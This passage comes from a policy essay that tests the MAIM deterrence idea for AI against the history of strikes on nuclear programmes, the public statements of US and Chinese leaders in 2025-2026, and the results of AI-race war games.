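Nearly all the attacks also happened during wars already under way. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes, both by Israel. They evidently didn't regard the American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in 1993 or the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as peacetime attacks. They also thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it. Their prediction failed when Israel attacked in 2025, but the attack fits their reasoning fairly well, because Israel and Iran had already fired at each other's territory in 2024.

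*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether 16 attacks on nuclear programs from 1942 to 2007 worked. Peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime raids caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. Israel had an unusually easy task in Iraq and Syria because each program depended on one main site.

They also found that the successful attacks came well before the nuclear threat was imminent, when attacks are hardest to justify under international law. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a red line at the start of a recursion comes late, when an attack is easiest to justify but, if the nuclear pattern holds, least likely to help. Attacking a half-built data center might achieve more, but the attacker would have to justify it by what somebody might do there in two years.

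### Two rivals that already have the bomb

None of the 16 attacks is a good model for a Chinese bombing of Indiana. The two studies mostly concern targets without nuclear weapons, and Fuhrmann gives few cases involving nuclear-armed ones. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1981. Only Iraq carried out an attack, firing Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and the missiles landed far from the reactor.

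The nuclear cases also differ from *Superintelligence Strategy* in the direction of attack. The paper expects a follower to restrain the leader, but in the nuclear cases a stronger state usually threatened a weaker one, as RAND's work on AI would suggest. *Unfair fights*, a study of rivals pursuing nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when a dominant power faces a weak but rising one, and that the danger is not especially high as a rising state nears equality. The United States and China are much closer to equals than Israel and Syria were. The United States and China fought in Korea, their policies diverge, and China is autocratic, so by Fuhrmann and Kreps's three factors an American attack on a Chinese project looks more likely than the reverse. None of the non-nuclear states hit by the strikes Fuhrmann lists was a democracy.

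Hendrycks and colleagues note that MAIM adds another shared vulnerability to mutual assured destruction rather than replacing it. Nuclear deterrence therefore protects the AI projects, at least from missiles.

But nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack on their owners. Starting in 2014, the United States reportedly used cyberattacks to try to sabotage North Korean missile tests, years after North Korea had the bomb. Ukrainian drones destroyed some of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. These cases make the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder believable even between nuclear powers. They give less reason to think the sabotage would work, since North Korea was testing intercontinental missiles by 2017.

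Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons help MAIM, and others hurt it. A country that tests a nuclear weapon soon becomes too dangerous to attack, so its rivals lose their chance to stop it. Training a better AI model gives no such protection until the model has helped to produce weapons or defenses, so a rival may have longer to act. An uncontrolled AI might also endanger far more people than a reactor in Syria did, so a saboteur could hope for more sympathy, perhaps even from some people in the country it attacked.

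The American nuclear monopoly gives reason to doubt that a lead brings domination. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, yet the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the early bomb was one scarce weapon, while superintelligence would speed up the development of every kind of weapon. But governments would have to believe this before superintelligence existed, and in 1964 Johnson's advisers persuaded themselves that a Chinese bomb, a much more familiar danger, was tolerable.

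Inspections may also reassure rivals less than defenders of MAIM hope. Osiraq was a civilian reactor supplied by France, and it was under international safeguards when Israel destroyed it. Israel's leaders did not believe inspectors could keep Iraq from using it to make a bomb. An AI data center is just as easy to turn to another use, and its inspectors would have to convince a rival with at least as much to fear as Israel had.

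## Do governments behave as though they are deterred?

If fear of sabotage were holding the United States or China back, we would expect four kinds of behavior, some of which outsiders could see. The deterred state would slow or reshape its most provocative projects, for instance by keeping people in charge of AI research to prevent recursive self-improvement. Its rival would signal which work it wouldn't tolerate, and the rival's agencies would prepare attacks. Officials in the deterred state would sometimes cite the danger of attack when explaining their choices.

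Some of these signs are better evidence of deterrence than others. Preparations for sabotage are weak evidence, because cyber commands prepare to disrupt rivals' technology anyway. A state that armors its data centers may expect an attack, but it evidently plans to continue developing AI. The strongest evidence would be a state that slowed its AI development and gave fear of attack as its reason.

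Leaders sometimes say that fear of retaliation restrains them. During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the United States would respond in kind to a Soviet attack, and that only lunatics or suicides would launch one. In 1967, McNamara explained assured destruction to the American public in a speech. Outsiders could learn without secret files that the two governments feared each other's missiles.

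### Racing in plain view

A state that feared sabotage would presumably be most careful with the parts of its AI project that a rival can easily see. The largest American data centers are the easiest part to see, and their capacity has more than tripled every year since August 2024.

Defenders of MAIM can answer that building data centers isn't a bid for dominance, and that MAIM isn't meant to apply to ordinary AI. The developers' plans for automated research are harder to explain this way. In October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced that the company aimed to have an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Thousands of copies of the fully automated researcher would amount to the recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja offer as a red line. Altman thus gave a target date for crossing that line, and Washington didn't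 stop him. Anthropic has also published figures on Claude's growing share of the company's research.

Companies aren't governments, and their managers may never have thought about Chinese sabotage. But if the White House expected an attack on a recursion, it would have a strong reason to restrain the companies, or at least keep them quiet.

### What the two governments say they want

In the opening statement of *America's AI Action Plan*, which his administration published in July 2025, President Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Presidents use such language freely, and he may have meant market share as much as military power. Still, a government that expected rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance would have reason to avoid saying it wanted dominance.

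The plan called for the data centers that handle the government's most sensitive work to withstand attacks by the most capable foreign states. This was an official reference to the danger MAIM depends on, but the proposed remedy was better protection, and the rest of the plan was about building faster.

China's "AI Plus" policy, from August 2025, is mostly about using AI. The government wants adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) discusses the influence China hopes to gain by spreading its technology abroad. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The argument for MAIM starts from a similar fear of monopoly, but Li proposed a new international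 organization in response.

China's emphasis on adoption has simpler explanations than restraint, including a shortage of chips and doubts about superintelligence, neither of which is related to American threats.

### Export controls and espionage

The United States has openly tried to hold Chinese AI back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts as meant to slow Chinese companies' development of advanced models. The main tool is export controls on chips, which do the kind of damage that MAIM threatens, though far more slowly. But China faces these controls whether or not it approaches an intelligence recursion, so it can't avoid them by showing restraint.

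The controls have also loosened and tightened for reasons that have little to do with any red line. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that summer it allowed them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 for 25 percent. By November 2026 Washington had changed direction again. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened its restrictions just before Trump met Xi. In 2025, at least, Washington doesn't seem to have thought that a Chinese project might soon threaten its survival, since it would hardly have allowed the sales for a share of the revenue if it had.

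The record of China's behavior includes a good deal of theft and copying. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking the company's AI secrets to benefit China. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can extract the logic of the publicly released models those systems are built on.

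Copying the leader's models may reduce a follower's motive for sabotage, because the follower would lose a source of progress if it wrecked the leader's project. This would change if research became so fast that copies went out of date before the follower could use them, which is also when the argument for MAIM predicts an attack. The follower's restraint today is therefore weak evidence of what it would do then.

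No government appears to have publicly accused another of sabotaging a frontier AI project. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers hit ordinary cloud services.

### Talks in Washington and Shenzhen

When Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 25, 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Accounts differ on how firmly the two leaders committed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that they only agreed to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, and that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke of "no specific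 new AI developments".

The dialogue's name may not mean that the two governments now share the fear behind MAIM. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". If the phrase covers AI in general, using it in a communiqué isn't evidence that either leader expects machines far better than humans at nearly everything.

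Both leaders also said publicly what should restrain AI. Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. Xi said AI should stay under human control. Trump's answer is stronger evidence than Xi's, and it suggests he is not deterred, because a president who feared that a reckless American company might provoke a Chinese attack would want more power over that company.

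Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year, and agreed on what BigGo Finance calls "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had talked about superintelligence with great interest, without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks mentioned the agreement.

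This understanding is about attacks that an AI might launch, not the attacks on AI that MAIM describes. Bessent also said that it had "nothing to do with competition", as quoted in Faisal (2026), *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*. In public, the two governments have given human control and shared risks as their reasons for talking. They don't seem to have mentioned fear of sabotage, and neither has named any AI research that it would treat as grounds for an attack.

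The incident channel could still support deterrence in the future. If a large Chinese training run collapsed for no obvious reason, Beijing could ask Washington about it before retaliating. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to have such conversations. But governments that feared only accidents would want the same channel, so we can't infer from its creation whether they fear sabotage.

The clearest offer of restraint came from a company. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their stated reason was fear of the technology. They suggested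 setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. That might give developers a more exact limit than "recursion" does, but a foreign government couldn't measure the perplexity of an unreleased model without getting inside the company.

### How officials see the race

As described earlier, Mazarr thinks neither side expects a sudden decisive moment. If he is right, neither government has much reason to threaten sabotage yet. He adds that this could change if a single threshold emerged that made one side face possible strategic defeat. He also warns that perceptions matter at least as much as facts, so a mistaken belief in such a threshold could be enough.

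Mazarr's summary is probably right about the general mood, but at least one senior American has spoken in starker terms. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times that if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might find themselves enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI. This is close to the first premise of MAIM, that a rival's superintelligence would mean domination. But Vance drew the opposite conclusion, that the danger was a reason to keep going. He feared Chinese progress and did not mention Chinese sabotage.

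Private companies add to this pressure. In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis suggests that a government may let its companies keep advancing because it worries that intervening would spoil its chance of winning. In that case, pressure from a rival makes the government speed up rather than slow down.

RAND found a similar pattern in six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise in which participants played advisers to the American president (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). They first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching human-level AI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government help after passing what it claimed was the threshold for human-level AI.

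Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. Those who thought that the first country to reach human-level AI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about the technology were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. RAND's main takeaways include both motives, but not fear that China would attack the American project.

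### Four explanations for the silence

In an April 2025 MIRI publication, Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, we don't already see threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress, and left the question for future research. There are at least four possible answers, and each would lead us to expect something different next.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| No project is dangerous enough yet | Warnings and sabotage begin as AI research becomes fully automated |
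| The threats or attacks are secret | Leaks, trials or opened archives eventually reveal them |
| Deterrence is working | A state able to start a recursion avoids one, and its records show that it feared an attack |
| There is no deterrent | A state starts a recursion, and rivals compete, copy or complain but don't attack |

The first explanation fits the technical evidence well, since no company has achieved full recursive self-improvement. But it explains the absence of attacks better than the absence of warnings. To deter a project, a threat has to reach the other side before the project succeeds, and Altman's target is little more than a year away. If Beijing means to stop such a project, it has reason to tell Washington soon. It may be waiting because its leaders don't believe the target will be met.

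Sabotage could stay secret for years. An early version of Stuxnet was in circulation by 2007, but the public did not learn of the worm until 2010. With a similar delay, sabotage that began when the MAIM paper came out might stay unknown until 2028. Sabotage of AI training can also come to light much sooner. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. The story reached the press within months, though a careful intelligence service would leave fewer traces than the intern did.

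If there has been secret sabotage, it can't have been very effective against the leading American AI companies, whose progress sped up in 2026. It also wouldn't have deterred a victim who mistook it for bad luck. If Beijing had privately told Washington through diplomats what it wouldn't tolerate, a deterrent could exist without any public sign of it, though Washington would then probably pressure its companies to comply.

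No state has yet been able to make an outright grab for dominance, so the fact that none has done so barely supports the third explanation, which defenders of MAIM might prefer. A state can only be deterred from something it could otherwise do. The absence of a recursion in 2026 is about as weak a sign of deterrence as the absence of nuclear war in 1940, when no state had nuclear weapons.

A rough calculation shows how little can be learned from silence alone. Start by giving each explanation a 25 percent chance. Suppose that the chance of seeing no public threats or sabotage is 95 percent if no project is dangerous enough yet, 95 percent if there is no deterrent, 90 percent if deterrence is working, and 70 percent if there are secret attacks, since some would probably have leaked. By Bayes' rule, the chance that deterrence is working becomes

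0.90 / (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26.

It has hardly moved from 25 percent.

The rest of the record is more useful. Developers are openly trying to automate AI research, and officials explain their choices without mentioning sabotage. If this behavior had an 80 percent chance under "not yet" and "no deterrent," 60 percent if the attacks are secret, and only 15 percent if deterrence is working, then the chance that deterrence is working falls to about 7 percent, with "not yet" and "no deterrent" at about 37 percent each. A defender of the deterrence claim could object that 15 percent is too low, because a deterrent against the recursion itself would leave developers free to do anything short of it. Raising that input to 50 percent puts the chance that deterrence is working at about 19 percent. All of these inputs are invented, and the dispute over the 15 percent is about how close to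 the recursion a deterred state would dare to go.

This evidence fits both "not yet" and "no deterrent". How rivals behave as AI research becomes more automated would help distinguish them. Protests from Chinese officials about particular American research programs, or unexplained failures clustered at the company closest to fully automating AI research, would support "not yet". If a company announced a working automated researcher and Beijing responded only with a larger budget, that would support "no deterrent".

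### Why success would be hard to see

Successful deterrence leaves nothing to photograph. The forbidden act doesn't happen, and any number of other causes could have prevented it.

It can remain unclear for decades whether a government was deterred. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had chemical weapons and had already used them against Iran. The American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq of terrible consequences if it used them against the coalition, and it didn't. After 2003, American forces captured tapes of Saddam Hussein's meetings and interrogated his officials, but scholars still disagree about whether he held back from fear of nuclear retaliation or for some other reason. Outsiders have no such recordings of governments' private discussions about AI.

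Governments that slow down because they fear sabotage also have reason to hide that motive. Delaney points out that if the United States gave in to Chinese threats, it might attribute the slowdown to its own safety concerns, which would be less humiliating than admitting fear of an attack. The absence of any mention of sabotage in official statements is therefore weaker evidence against deterrence than it seems. The problem is less serious at present because governments have slowed down very little, which leaves little for a hidden motive to explain.

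A state deterred by the risk of detection would first restrain the projects its rivals can see, and might move provocative work somewhere hidden. American developers have instead built enormous sites in the open and published figures on automated research. There may be secret projects too, but they wouldn't explain why the visible ones have grown so fast.

### What happens in war games

War games let researchers watch people handle a situation that hasn't occurred. The best documented one on an AI race is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

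Players usually form four teams: two governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. Every turn, each team chooses two policy actions and decides how to spend its AI research effort, without knowing what the others are choosing. Teams can also keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic power. The teams are racing towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

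Spying and hacking were widespread in these games. In "quite a few" games, the runner-up attacked to keep the leader from reaching the final technology. In one typical case, China and the company Tencent launched a cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project, or to steal the technology if they could. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Attacks on the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it. Where governments agreed to slow down, at least one team usually cheated. Facilitators almost always offered the winning team a chance to delay its AI for safety, and no team accepted.

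These results support the claim that deterrence "already exists" in the second sense, willingness, since players who fall behind often attack. They count against a working deterrent, because the leaders kept racing and provoked those attacks. However, new players can't learn from 42 earlier games, and they might have been more careful if they had known how often the runner-up attacks. The facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI and came to see agreements that protect each state's autonomy as critical.

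Abecassis had similar experiences in the AI 2027 exercises and in a game he calls Superintelligence Rising, presumably Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 of the AI 2027 exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario of the same name, in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In the games Abecassis saw, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, which slowed both sides without stopping either. He had not yet seen a game in which hacking or even missile strikes could halt AI development. He calls this a limited sample and doesn't say how many games it included.

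If the real world resembled these games, states would be vulnerable to sabotage and willing to carry it out, but the threat of it would not deter them, and the race would continue more slowly.

Such games are limited evidence because their results depend on the people who run them. The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising had helped design the game and also wrote up the findings. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many included an attack. The facilitator largely decides whether sabotage stops a project, so the finding that it causes only delay may reflect what the designers already believed. A player in an AI Futures game complained in *thoughts on ai safety megagame design* that such simulations depend on quick rulings by a busy game master.

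The players were also unusual. Twenty-one of the 43 games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and most players already knew a good deal about AI. The facilitators found that Western players were less comfortable playing China. A game also ends soon after the final attack, so players don't have to live with the war that follows and may attack more readily than a real government would.

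Another limit is that Two Moonshots was run only six times. An outcome with a 39 percent chance of occurring in each run would still be absent from all six about one time in twenty. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations, so it could reduce this problem, but repeating a game with similar players and the same assumptions would make the result more precise without making it more realistic.

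Crisis simulations are better at revealing a misunderstanding than at estimating how often one would occur. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door simulation he helped organize with American and Chinese teams. The Americans thought they were signaling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If that happened over an AI project, a state could hold back as MAIM requires and still appear to its rival to be preparing an attack.
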